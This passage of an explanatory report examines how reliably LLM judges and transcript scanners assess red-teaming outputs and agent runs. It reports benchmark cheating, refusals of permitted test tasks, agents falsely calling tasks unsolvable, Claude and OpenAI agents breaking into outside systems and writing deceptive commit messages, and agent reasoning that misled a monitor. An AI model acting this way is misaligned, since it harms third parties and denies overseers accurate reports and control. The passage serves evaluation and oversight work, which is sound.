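Judges may also be lenient towards related models. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google's guidance on auditing judges warns of this. Such leniency is hard to detect without human labels. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges, including GPT-4o mini, on 300 answers that GPT-4o mini had written to questions in areas such as regulated financial advice. GPT-4o mini gave all of its own answers the same safety label in all six languages tested. Several unrelated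 judges were nearly as uniform, so this is not clear evidence of self-preference. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the same answers unsafe, but the study had no human labels to show which judge was right.

Testing whether a judge model favours replies from related models requires human-labelled replies from at least two models and judges from at least two families. Suppose judge A misses 20% of the harmful replies from a model in its own family and 8% of those from an unrelated model. Judge A may be biased, or the first model's harmful replies may be harder to recognise. If judge B, from another company, misses 8% of both sets, bias becomes the likelier explanation.

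### Judges that ignore the written policy

Organisations differ about what is unsafe. For example, an AI assistant for crime writers has to describe violence, which a children's homework tool shouldn't do. Evaluators usually write an organisation's policy into the judge's prompt and assume that the judge applies it.

Alloula and colleagues tested this assumption on 13 judges, using prompts in five languages, labelled by professional annotators. They first deleted the policy, and average accuracy changed by at most 0.02, presumably because their standard policy resembles the one the judges had learned in training. An ordinary comparison with human labels therefore can't show whether a judge is using the policy.

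They then wrote two altered versions of the policy. One allowed any mention of self-harm and prohibited any mention of sexual content. The other prohibited any mention of a sensitive subject, including a neutral question about where to find help. On the multilingual prompts, more than 15% of the labels should have changed, but the judges changed about 5%. Accuracy fell by as much as 0.15.

Alloula and colleagues largely ruled out the possibility that the judges were just bad at following unusual instructions. They tested a policy under which only ball sports were unsafe, and most judges applied it without error. The exceptions were the Claude models and Cohere's Tiny Aya, which got between 15% and 45% of cases wrong when the material was harmful in the ordinary sense but unrelated to sport. In another control, the researchers kept the two altered policies but removed all mention of safety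 and asked the judges to sort texts into class 1 and class 2. The judges then changed more than twice as many labels, but still fewer than they should have.

Neutral label names are worth trying, but they are only a partial fix. Alloula and colleagues also caution that a judge that adapts more readily to its prompt is more vulnerable to wrong or irrelevant information in it.

An evaluator can run the same policy swap on their own judge, using a separate sample of cases where the organisation's policy departs from the usual one. If these cases make up only 5% of a larger test set, a judge can get all of them wrong and still score 95%. The judge should label the sample with the policy, without it, and with the relevant rule reversed. If the labels stay the same in all three conditions, the judge is not basing them on the policy.

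Judges also have trouble with subtle harms. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared judgments of the same replies across translations and, for regulated advice, across ten rewordings of each reply. Judges were generally less consistent about regulated advice than about violence and crime. One judge, Command A, gave matching safety labels across languages 98.7% of the time on regulated advice, but its Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.09 because it gave almost everything the same label.

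### When judges did little better than a coin flip

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) reports the most severe result for red-teaming. It argues that developers validate safety judges on one kind of material and red-teamers then use them on another. The material can differ in three ways: each victim model (the model under attack) has its own writing style, the attack can distort the output, and the requested behaviour can be plain, such as explicit violence, or ambiguous, such as subtle propaganda.

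The researchers ran five attacks on four open models (a small and a large version of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 32B), using 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. Direct prompting repeats the plain request. GCG appends a string of characters optimised by a program, and a variant called GCG-REINFORCE also uses a judge's feedback to guide the optimisation. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the request. Best-of-N makes small random changes to the request and samples up to 10,000 replies.

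That produced too many outputs for people to label, so the researchers first ran a judge called StrongREJECT and kept only the outputs it marked as harmful. People then scored 6,642 of these from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves and hired annotators for the other 4,272. When they rechecked 90 of the hired annotators' labels, they agreed with the annotators on whether the output was harmful 95% of the time.

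StrongREJECT flagged 6,642 outputs as harmful, but people judged only 1,437 of them (22%) to be harmful, so nearly four in five flags were false positives. A stricter labelling rule would have confirmed even fewer successful attacks, because the one used counted partial help with caveats and even instructions that would fail in practice.

Schwinn and colleagues next tested four specialised judges from 2024: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. They balanced the labels so that half of the outputs for each combination of model and attack were harmful, which left 2,746 outputs. The judges' average accuracy was about 57%, compared with 50% for guessing.

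Performance depended on the combination of judge, victim model and attack. On replies to direct prompts, the HarmBench classifier scored 45% when the victim was Llama 3.1 8B and 58% when it was the larger Gemma. Replies from smaller models were slightly harder to judge overall. Changing the threshold for "harmful" didn't make the judges reliable. On Llama 3.1 8B, the share of the time JailJudge scored a randomly chosen harmful output above a harmless one ranged from 48% under GCG-REINFORCE to 64% under GCG, where 50% is chance.

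The "coin flip" result applies only to outputs that the StrongREJECT filter had flagged as harmful. The filter removed the plain refusals, which almost any judge gets right, and kept harmless outputs that one judge had already misclassified. Accuracy on everything the victim models wrote would be much higher. But an attack success rate counts exactly those outputs that a judge has marked as harmful, so errors on them directly affect the published figure. Nobody read the outputs that StrongREJECT passed as safe, so the study can't show how many harmful ones the filter missed.

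Schwinn and colleagues corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision for that attack, the share of outputs it flagged as harmful that people confirmed. In their main example, with the small Gemma model as the target, the Best-of-N attack had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it.

They also released two datasets. ReliableBench contains the 41 requests, out of 100, on which the judges were most accurate, averaging 70%. That figure probably overstates their accuracy, because the researchers used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure accuracy. Restricting the benchmark to requests that are easy to judge also changes what it measures, because it excludes ambiguous harms. JudgeStressTest contains 971 outputs on which at most one of the four judges was right. The judges tended to fail on the same outputs. One judge's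 accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on outputs that the other three all got wrong. The set is useful for finding weaknesses in a new judge, but it can't provide an error rate for ordinary use because its cases were selected for difficulty.

### Why many attempts collect a judge's mistakes

Best-of-N did so badly after correction because of how red-teamers count success. They usually score a request as a success if the judge marks any of the replies as harmful. Suppose a model never produces anything harmful and the judge has a false-alarm rate *f*. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one alarm in *N* replies is

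1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1% for a single reply, 63% for 100 replies and over 99% for 500. At 500 replies per request, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on nearly every request. This can happen even if no one tries to fool the judge, because the attack keeps drawing replies until the judge flags one. If real successes are rarer than the judge's mistakes, the flagged reply is probably a mistake.

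Suppose the judge flags 90% of harmful replies and 1% of harmless ones. If an attack makes one attempt per request and gets a harmful reply 30% of the time, about 97% of the judge's flags will be correct. If another attack makes 1,000 attempts per request and only one reply in 1,000 is harmful, the judge will almost certainly record a success on every request, but only about 8% of its flags will be correct.

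Multiplying by precision would cut the second attack's success rate from 100% to 8%. This is the right figure for the chance that the reply the judge picked out is harmful. It is too low as an estimate of whether the attack ever worked, because a batch of 1,000 such replies has a 63% chance of containing at least one harmful reply, and an attacker who could recognise a useful answer would find it. The correction by Schwinn and colleagues can therefore turn an overestimate into an underestimate, and their ranking of the attacks might change if success meant getting at least one harmful reply.

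They recommend collecting several alarms for each request instead of stopping at the first. At a precision of 22%, it takes 13 alarms to be 95% sure that at least one is real, again assuming independent errors. But a judge that misunderstands a particular request may be wrong all 13 times, so a person has to read some of the replies. If the attack uses a judge's feedback, the final scoring should at least use a different judge.

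### Evidence that judges work

Biskupski and Kleber reach a much more favourable conclusion, finding judge models a viable alternative to human evaluation for basic quality and security checks. Their eight datasets cover harmful behaviour, illegal activity, personal information, brand damage, malicious code, jailbreaks (attacks that get past a model's safeguards), factual accuracy and similarity of meaning. The best judge, GPT-4o prompted to reason step by step, reached an F1 score of 0.96. Several open models with about 32 billion parameters or more also did well. Over five repeated runs, each of the 12 judges that reached this stage had a self-agreement rate of at least 95.5%.

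Up to 98% of the explanations from GPT-4o and the open model QwQ were of high quality. In the few poor ones, the judge had interpreted the task differently from the annotator. Asking a judge to review its own first answer mostly made the results slightly worse.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes how MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, improved the 21 automated evaluators it runs over its products' messages. At first only 0.6% of their flags were correct. The company softened the rubrics, chose a judge model separately for each evaluator and required repeated runs to agree before raising a flag. Precision rose to 49%, and the evaluators still caught every case in a synthetic set of egregious failures. That precision is high enough to make the flags worth an analyst's time, but far too low for issuing "unsafe" as a verdict. The result also doesn't show how many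 milder failures the softer rubrics let through.

Judges were nearly as good as people in one study and nearly useless in another, and much of the difference lies in the material they were tested on. Biskupski and Kleber used 534 single-turn items in English, split roughly evenly between bad and acceptable cases. Only 34 of the items were jailbreaks. One person labeled every item, so there is no measure of agreement between human labelers. Biskupski and Kleber acknowledge that they did not test whether the judges withstand attacks.

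Two of the other studies used the HarmBench classifier, so their results can be compared fairly directly. It was 83% accurate on the balanced set of 100 replies that Eiras and colleagues used, and 45% to 58% accurate on the balanced sets of direct-prompt replies from two models in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Since the judge was the same, the gap must come from differences in the outputs, how the researchers selected them and how people labelled them.

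Base rates explain another part of the apparent conflict between the two studies. Suppose GPT-4o's score of 0.96 means that it flags 96% of harmful replies and 4% of harmless ones. If 1% of replies are harmful, as might happen when an attack draws thousands of them, only about 20% of the replies it flags would be harmful, which is close to StrongREJECT's 22%.

The type of judge may matter too. All four judges that did poorly in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were specialised. Biskupski and Kleber also found that specialised judges performed worse on average than a general model of similar size, with ShieldGemma close to chance. That comparison is a little unfair, since some of the tasks lay outside what those judges were trained for. Neither study tested strong general models on heavily attacked outputs, so it is unclear how much a better judge would help there. For single replies with obvious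 harms and no attack, the favourable evidence is good enough to justify automated verdicts, subject to a local check.

### A test procedure

RAND, a nonprofit research institute, has released free software for much of this work. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The evaluator supplies a set of outputs and the judge's prompt and rubric. A language model produces altered versions of each output, which a person can accept, edit or reject. The software then runs the judge and reports how often its label matches the expected one.

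Dev and colleagues tested four judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick) on material from two red-teaming benchmarks. These are the average shares of expected labels.

| Alteration | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|
| None (same output again) | 68% | 83% |
| Spacing and indentation changed (three versions) | 50–62% | 73–83% |
| Reworded with the same meaning | 72% | 58% |
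| Lengthened with the same content | 77% | 65% |
| Rewritten so that the correct label reverses | 63% | 50% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in formatting disrupt judges more than changes in wording do. The HarmBench column fits this conclusion, but in the FORTRESS column rewording was more disruptive. The bottom row is more worrying because it suggests that judges often failed to notice when a reply had changed from harmful to harmless or vice versa.

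All of these figures are preliminary. Dev and colleagues describe using ten outputs per benchmark, although the HarmBench percentages look like fractions of fifteen. A judge that gets nine out of ten right could have a true accuracy between about 56% and 99%. The scores also mix errors caused by the indentation with errors the judge would have made anyway. A judge that mislabels an original output will probably mislabel the indented version too. An evaluator should therefore also run the judge on the original outputs, then count how many labels change from harmful to safe and how many change from safe to harmful.

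Someone should also read the altered outputs. In one set of 16 agent transcripts that the software had altered to contain violations, the reviewer had to correct 14. After the corrections, Claude Opus 4.5 missed five of the 16 violations and GPT-4o missed two.

A sensible minimum for the alterations is about 100 outputs, half of them harmful. If a judge gets 90 right, its true accuracy is probably between 82% and 95%.

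A team using the software still needs human labels on real red-teaming outputs. For each combination of victim model and attack, labeling 60 harmful and 60 harmless replies is enough to estimate a sensitivity or specificity of around 80% to within about ten points. Four models and five attacks would need 2,400 labels. A team that can't label that many should test fewer combinations at the same sample size and issue verdicts only for those.

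Attacks that make many attempts need a different test sample. If a judge raises no false alarms on 300 harmless replies, its false-alarm rate is probably below 1%, but a rate just under that would still count most failed 100-attempt attacks as successes. Having people label about 100 of the judge's alarms from each such attack is more efficient, and it directly measures precision, the share of alarms that are correct.

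No standard defines how bad a result must be before a tool should stop issuing verdicts. The limits below are suggestions, and a team should set its own before running the tests.

| Test | Stop issuing verdicts when |
|---|---|
| Same output again | More than 5% of labels change |
| Correct label reversed | The judge misses more than 10% of the reversals |
| Length, layout, wording or style changed | The error rates move by as much as the difference between models that the tool is meant to detect |
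| Policy swapped | The judge gets most of the policy-specific cases wrong |
| Human labels for one model and attack | Sensitivity is not clearly above the false-alarm rate |
| Human labels on alarms from a many-attempt attack | Fewer than half of the alarms are correct |

The 5% limit is realistic, given the repeat agreement that Biskupski and Kleber measured. Reversed labels deserve a strict limit because the altered replies are supposed to be clear-cut, and a judge that fails on them should issue no verdicts until someone has found the cause. The other failures may be confined to one attack or one part of the policy, in which case the tool can withhold verdicts there and continue elsewhere. Sensitivity to style mainly threatens comparisons. A 24-point shift in the miss rate, as Eiras and colleagues found, would undermine a claim that a new defence had cut successful attacks from 30% to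 20%.

The Google guidance that Lagonsin describes recommends running the judge repeatedly to measure its stability, and treats large swings as a sign that the rubric is too ambiguous. It also recommends measuring chance-corrected agreement with human experts, using a separate judge for each criterion so that polished writing doesn't raise the score for accuracy, and comparing at least two different models. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, since Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their four judges were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong.

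A published ranking can't replace these tests. Norman and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on one benchmark and twentieth on another. A passing result can also become outdated, because companies sometimes update the models behind their APIs without announcing it. An evaluator should therefore keep the labelled outputs and retest the judge on them at regular intervals and whenever the judge, the rubric or the set of attacks changes.

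## Reading agent transcripts for failures that scores miss

An agent's run can last for hundreds of steps, but most benchmarks score only the end of it. A program checks the final answer or runs some tests, then records a pass or a fail. That result can be correct by the program's rule and still be misleading. The agent may have passed by cheating, or failed because the task was broken or because it refused to try. It may also have done damage on the way to a correct answer, or given a false account of its work. A person or an automated reader has to go through the transcript to find out whether any of this happened.

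### Passes that agents did not earn

One task in CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, requires the agent to run three scripts in order and report the labels of two lines in the final plot. GPT-5.4 read the labels in the plotting script's code and never ran the scripts. A program that checks only the labels can't distinguish this from an honest run. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, used judge models to find the shortcut, and a person confirmed it. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, they also found agents that had searched the project's later history and copied the developers' fix.

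*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* covers 21,730 runs by nine models on nine benchmarks. The researchers analysed 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks with Docent, a tool in which a language model searches transcripts for behaviour described in a rubric. On AssistantBench, which sets web research questions, they found eight cases where an agent had located the benchmark's answers online.

Eight runs would hardly change an average, but a flaw in the set-up can do far more damage. One of the agents distributed with TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, had real test questions among the worked examples in its prompt. The same team discovered this only after they had paid for the runs, and they dropped that agent from their results.

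A judge model needs background information to recognise cheating. In a hacking challenge, for example, finding a password in a file could be the intended solution or a leak. According to NIST, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) therefore gives its three judge models the transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what counts as cheating and what doesn't. An "other" category covers methods not on the list.

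CAISI's judges can also mark whether the cheating led directly to a successful solution, which matters when correcting a score. An agent that searches the web for the answer, finds nothing and then solves the task properly has cheated, but its pass may still reflect real ability.

### Failures unrelated to ability

UK AISI found a serious problem of this kind in its own cybersecurity tests. It ran nine models from two developers on 71 hacking challenges, ten times each, producing 6,390 transcripts. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the challenges at least once. Researchers then read a sample of failed runs from ten tasks and noticed that one model, anonymised as B4, kept refusing. B4 usually typed its refusals into the tool for submitting answers, so the software counted them as wrong answers.

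About 30% of B4's transcripts were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in those transcripts were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". Across 710 attempts, B4 called the submission tool 60,000 times.

How much B4's refusals distorted its score depends on which challenges it refused. UK AISI counted a challenge as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. If B4 had refused 30% of attempts at random, it would still have made about seven real attempts at a typical challenge, and its score would probably have fallen only a little. If it refused the same challenges every time, the score would contain no information about whether it could solve them. The refusals seem to have been concentrated on particular challenges. UK AISI plotted one attempt at each of ten challenges that no model solved, and B4 hardly used its programming tools in seven of those attempts.

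Other models gave up more gradually. A1, for example, began a resignation message with "My dearest friend, after much deep reflection and careful consideration". As A1 and two models from the other developer wrote longer messages, they called tools less often. The set-up may have made this worse, because the software prompted a model to continue whenever it failed to call a tool, and these prompts took up space in the model's working context.

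The evidence on refusals is strong because it comes from message counts and a search for fixed phrases. The evidence on models giving up is weaker because UK AISI used a judge model to label messages from only 20 of the tasks, showed it one message at a time and did not validate its labels. All nine models date from May 2025 or earlier, so the rates are of little use for judging current models.

Agents sometimes fail because the task is faulty. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, agents met at least one obstacle in the environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. These obstacles didn't necessarily cause the failures, since an agent can get past a crash and then answer wrongly. Mohl and colleagues found clearer cases in CORE-Bench, where one agent failed for reporting a line's colour as "light blue" when the expected answer was "blue".

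### Harm on the way to an answer

Web benchmarks often give an agent the same score of zero for declining to answer as for leaking a user's credit card details during a failed attempt. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* makes this point and reports that some agents used the wrong credit card to book flights. A test that checked only whether the booking existed would pass such a run.

The harm can also fall on people outside the test. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a target and retrieve secret text. The agent was told it had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment and left the connection open.

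| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database. |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mistook a real company for the fictional target, which had nearly the same name. It downloaded user data and deleted an account. |
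| An internal research model | Lost contact with its target when the machine shut down on schedule, then broke into an unrelated organisation's system nearby. |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally made its target unreachable, then broke into an outside system and read one person's private information. |

A flag check would record only whether the agent had found the secret text. It would also leave out the agent's attempts to give up, which count in its favour. The early Opus 4.6 model tried to abandon the exercise when it realised it could no longer reach the target, but the command for giving up didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run.

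### False accounts of the work

An agent's closing message is often the easiest part of a transcript to read, but it may be untrue. Dubois and colleagues found models that gave up on hacking challenges and claimed the challenge was unsolvable or the computer environment was faulty. A reader who believed these claims would blame the test for a failure caused by the model giving up.

But some of these claims are true, as the Opus 4.6 incident shows. The reader has to look for tool output that would support the claim, such as an error message or a failed connection. Claims of success need the same check. In the date example, the reader has to find the edit at step 14 to see that the agent did not fix the bug.

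An agent can also make false statements as part of the task itself. Anthropic searched the records of Mythos 5's training and found runs in which the model entered invented personal or financial information in forms. The model reasoned that this was acceptable because the website was a mock-up, which it was. About 0.025% of the training runs contained reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour that the model justified in this way. These runs were concentrated in a subset of tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, and some of those tasks had a flaw that made the intended solution unavailable.

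### Seven steps for analysing logs

People can't read thousands of long transcripts, so most teams read a few and automate the rest. Dubois and colleagues divide the work into seven steps in a paper that draws on practice at UK AISI, CAISI and several other organisations. They call any automated search a scanner, whether it looks for fixed phrases or uses a judge model.

1. Decide what the analysis is for, such as finding out whether a low score reflects a lack of skill or a faulty test.
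2. Put the logs in a database, remove incomplete runs and add useful information such as the intended solutions.
3. Read some of the logs.
4. Narrow the question to something that leaves signs in a transcript, such as refusals.
5. Build a scanner and try it on a small number of transcripts, then on more.
6. Compare its results with human labels.
7. Use the results to repair the test, rerun the affected tasks or carry out a statistical analysis.

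People are most tempted to skip the third step, reading the transcripts. Dubois and colleagues recommend reading some in full and only the beginning and end of others, to cover more of them. Random samples are useful, but some runs deserve particular attention. If an agent passes in suspiciously few steps, it may have found a shortcut. If a model solves hard tasks but fails easy ones, some tasks may be broken. Runs that ended at a token limit can reveal faulty tools.

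Reading transcripts can also reveal problems that nobody would have thought to search for. Researchers discovered only later that error messages in AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, displayed a folder path containing the word "benchmark". A model that read the path could work out that it was being tested.

The worked example in the paper shows why the steps often have to be repeated. After a keyword search missed many refusals, Dubois and colleagues had a judge sort transcripts into four groups: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and persistent refusal. On 400 samples labelled by a researcher, the scanner's F1 score for detecting any refusal was 0.998. But when they looked through the results, they noticed the models that had abandoned the task and called it unsolvable, and they had to widen the definition of indirect refusal to include them. The score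 had not exposed this gap, presumably because the researcher and the judge used the same definitions.

Dubois and colleagues advise that the comparison with human labels include transcripts the scanner did not flag. Otherwise, the evaluator can measure false alarms but not misses. The manual check in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* covered only flagged logs, so it can't show how many shortcuts or harmful actions the search missed.

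Much of this can be done in Inspect Scout, the free scanning tool that goes with Inspect. It comes with scanners for refusals, for signs that a model knows it is being tested and for attempts to use unavailable tools. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes how the institute built Scout with the company Meridian Labs. According to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, the US centre also helped shape its features.

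### How much scanners miss

Mohl and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on how well scanners find faults in agent benchmarks. They wrote instructions for detecting four kinds of flaw and gave them to two judge models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Human reviewers then checked 742 flagged and unflagged transcripts. Because flagged transcripts were overrepresented, the researchers reweighted the results to estimate performance on the full set. Each cell below gives sensitivity, then specificity.

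| Flaw | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 4.6 | Flagged by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could find the answer without doing the task | 70%, 84% | 42%, 95% | 75%, 80% |
| A correct answer could fail because of its format | 25%, 97% | 45%, 89% | 61%, 87% |
| The answer was easy to guess | 93%, 86% | 44%, 94% | 93%, 83% |
| Tools or the environment did not work | 74%, 89% | 17%, 92% | 78%, 83% |

These figures are too low to treat an unflagged transcript as clean. Sonnet 4.6 missed about five in six of the transcripts with broken tools. GPT-5.4 caught more of them, but its F1 score of 0.27 on that flaw implies that only about one in six of its flags was correct. The estimates are rough because confirmed flaws were rare. The true rate behind GPT-5.4's 74% could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 100%.

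Many false alarms occurred because the scanners lacked context. CORE-Bench leaves out some Python packages so that the agent has to install them, but the scanners reported this as a fault. They also flagged almost every run of CVE-Bench for access to hidden information, although that benchmark is a hacking test in which agents are supposed to find such information.

The reviewers could see the scanners' output while they labelled the test transcripts. This probably helped them find flaws they would have missed on their own, but it may also have made them more likely to agree with the scanner. If the scanner and the reviewer both missed a flaw, the study counted the transcript as clean, so the real sensitivities may be lower than reported. Mohl and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers may have missed some flaws.

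A scanner with modest sensitivity can still help to establish that a flaw is uncommon. Suppose a share *v* of transcripts contain the flaw and the reader catches a share *s* of those. If the transcripts are independent, the chance of finding nothing in *n* of them is

(1 − *sv*)^*n*.

To rule out with 95% confidence that a flaw affects 5% or more of transcripts, a person who catches 80% of cases needs to read about 75 transcripts without finding the flaw. A scanner that catches 50% needs about 120. Mohl and colleagues calculated these sample sizes before their test, in which Sonnet 4.6 caught 17% of broken-tool cases. A scanner with that sensitivity would need about 350 transcripts. The calculation also assumes that every detection is real, so a person has to check whatever the scanner flags.

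### A search that missed an incident

Even an excellent scanner can't find anything in a transcript it never receives. Anthropic faced this problem after its models broke into outside systems. In July 2026, it scanned about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and on July 30 it disclosed three incidents.

Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and relied on an AI agent for the search. The agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic's staff discovered the set in August while gathering records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. When they scanned it, they found the January incident involving the early version of Opus 4.6.

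Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts (just under 2%), which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

This is much better evidence than the July search provided, mainly because it didn't depend on someone correctly guessing which tests had internet access. It is weaker evidence about how reliably Claude recognises an incident, because finding four out of four incidents is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 40%, and the people who designed the search already knew what those four looked like.

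### Taking the agent's word for it

In its July report, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. It said Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. The evidence was that the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that the targets were simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew the explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims from the models' statements alone. People had read these transcripts, so the mistake can't be blamed on automation.

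The Mythos 5 run shows how easy the mistake was to make. The model wrote that PyPI's sign-up page "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step, it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be wrong, then concluded with fair confidence that the internet was simulated. It held this view for most of the run. When security companies' scanners installed the package, it described them as a realistic part of the exercise.

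Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise a real system by showing each tool output from the run, on its own, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It could therefore read the evidence correctly, but something in the preceding context led it to a different conclusion.

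The researchers also edited the transcript just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, adding stronger evidence that the internet was real, and reran the model from that point. The share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it carried on stayed at about 45%. If the model had continued because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it stop more often. It abandoned the original upload in every rerun only after the researchers inserted a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated alternative.

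Anthropic interrupted copies of the run at many points to ask Mythos 5 whether its actions could affect real systems. Mythos 5 acknowledged that they could in up to 88% of its answers shortly after it had settled on its plan, but in almost none by the time it published the package. It also admitted possible harm more often when the question was described as a private note (27% of the time, compared with 13%). These answers are hard to interpret because they changed with the wording of the question.

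Anthropic also used tools that translate the model's internal activity into words. In 19% of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called the environment simulated, the translation contained signs that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the translations can contain things that aren't in the model's internal activity. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest. It concludes that Mythos 5 was reckless and reasoned in a biased way, which is compatible with the model having partly convinced itself that the environment was simulated.

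The same checks led to different conclusions about the other models. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. Stronger evidence that the company was real did not change its behaviour. When the researchers added a notice forbidding access, it engaged with the site in about 23% of reruns, down from about 69%, and most of the remaining engagement was only reading.

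A single transcript can't show whether a model's good behaviour was typical. In one transcript, an internal research model stopped when it recognised the name of a real company, which looks like good judgement. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

### How a judge comes to share the agent's view

The explanation that misled Anthropic's staff in July also misled one of its automated monitors, which uses Claude Opus 4.8 to check transcripts for sabotage and extreme recklessness after a run. In a test, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions and would probably have missed the incident. When the researchers removed Mythos 5's reasoning and left the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

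The agent didn't have to try to deceive the monitor to persuade it. Uploading a malicious package may be part of the task in a sealed exercise, but uploading it to the public internet is an attack. Clues about where the package is going are scattered across the tool outputs from many steps, while the agent states an answer directly and repeatedly in its reasoning. If the monitor accepts that answer as fact, it can apply its rules perfectly and still conclude that the upload was allowed. The judge in *ImpossibleBench* that accepted "backward compatibility" as a reason for matching a faulty test probably made a similar mistake.

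Removing the reasoning does not always work. The same monitor flagged the internal research model's attack only because the model had written about the harm. When given only the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged nothing. It flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during that model's attack, perhaps because Opus 4.7 openly described its target as real.

A tool could therefore run the judge twice, once with the agent's reasoning and once without, and send the transcript to a person if either reading flags it. This would have caught all three runs that Anthropic tested. It would also double the cost and produce more false alarms. Anthropic doesn't report how often the monitor flags harmless runs without the reasoning.

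The question a judge is given may also matter. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, which did find the Mythos 5 run, began with network addresses in the record instead of asking whether the behaviour was acceptable. An agent can more easily argue that an action was permitted than that a public address was not in the record. Anthropic has not tested this explanation directly, but it is a good reason to have a judge establish what happened before considering whether it was allowed.

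### An investigation that relied on AI readers

The largest published example of delegated reading comes from the investigation of an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the company's systems while taking a hacking test. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the agents' behaviour. They describe their investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

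The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They gave most of the reading to other agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed further agents of their own. This used about $400,000 in computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, and OpenAI provided the credits for free. The reading agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators tried to check samples of it, but the reports were hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings.

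Some of the errors were simple. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, which was harder to detect. In one case, an agent in the attack used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and described the change in an inaccurate, innocent-sounding message. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another agent to review the summary, it replied that the summary might have overstated the problem, because the attacker had obtained approval from the other agents taking part.

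A second opinion made the account worse here, probably because both reviewers were the same model and had the same weakness. Wijk and colleagues warn that their anecdotes may therefore be too charitable about the agents' reasoning and deception, and may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

GPT-5.6 Sol had a further conflict of interest, if a model can have one, because about 5% of the agents in the attack were running it. The investigators did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have noticed.

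Wijk and colleagues believe that a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But they did not have that time, and they consider the investigation completely infeasible without AI. At an ordinary reading speed, one person would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens. Even if each of the 1,300 transcripts had been only that long, reading them all would have taken about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work. The team published its findings, but with less confidence than it would have in an investigation of a simpler incident that people could check by hand.

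## Estimating the cost of human review

A team that wants people to check a judge model's work has to decide how many transcripts it can afford to read. The cost in person-minutes is

*n*(*mr* + *dt*),

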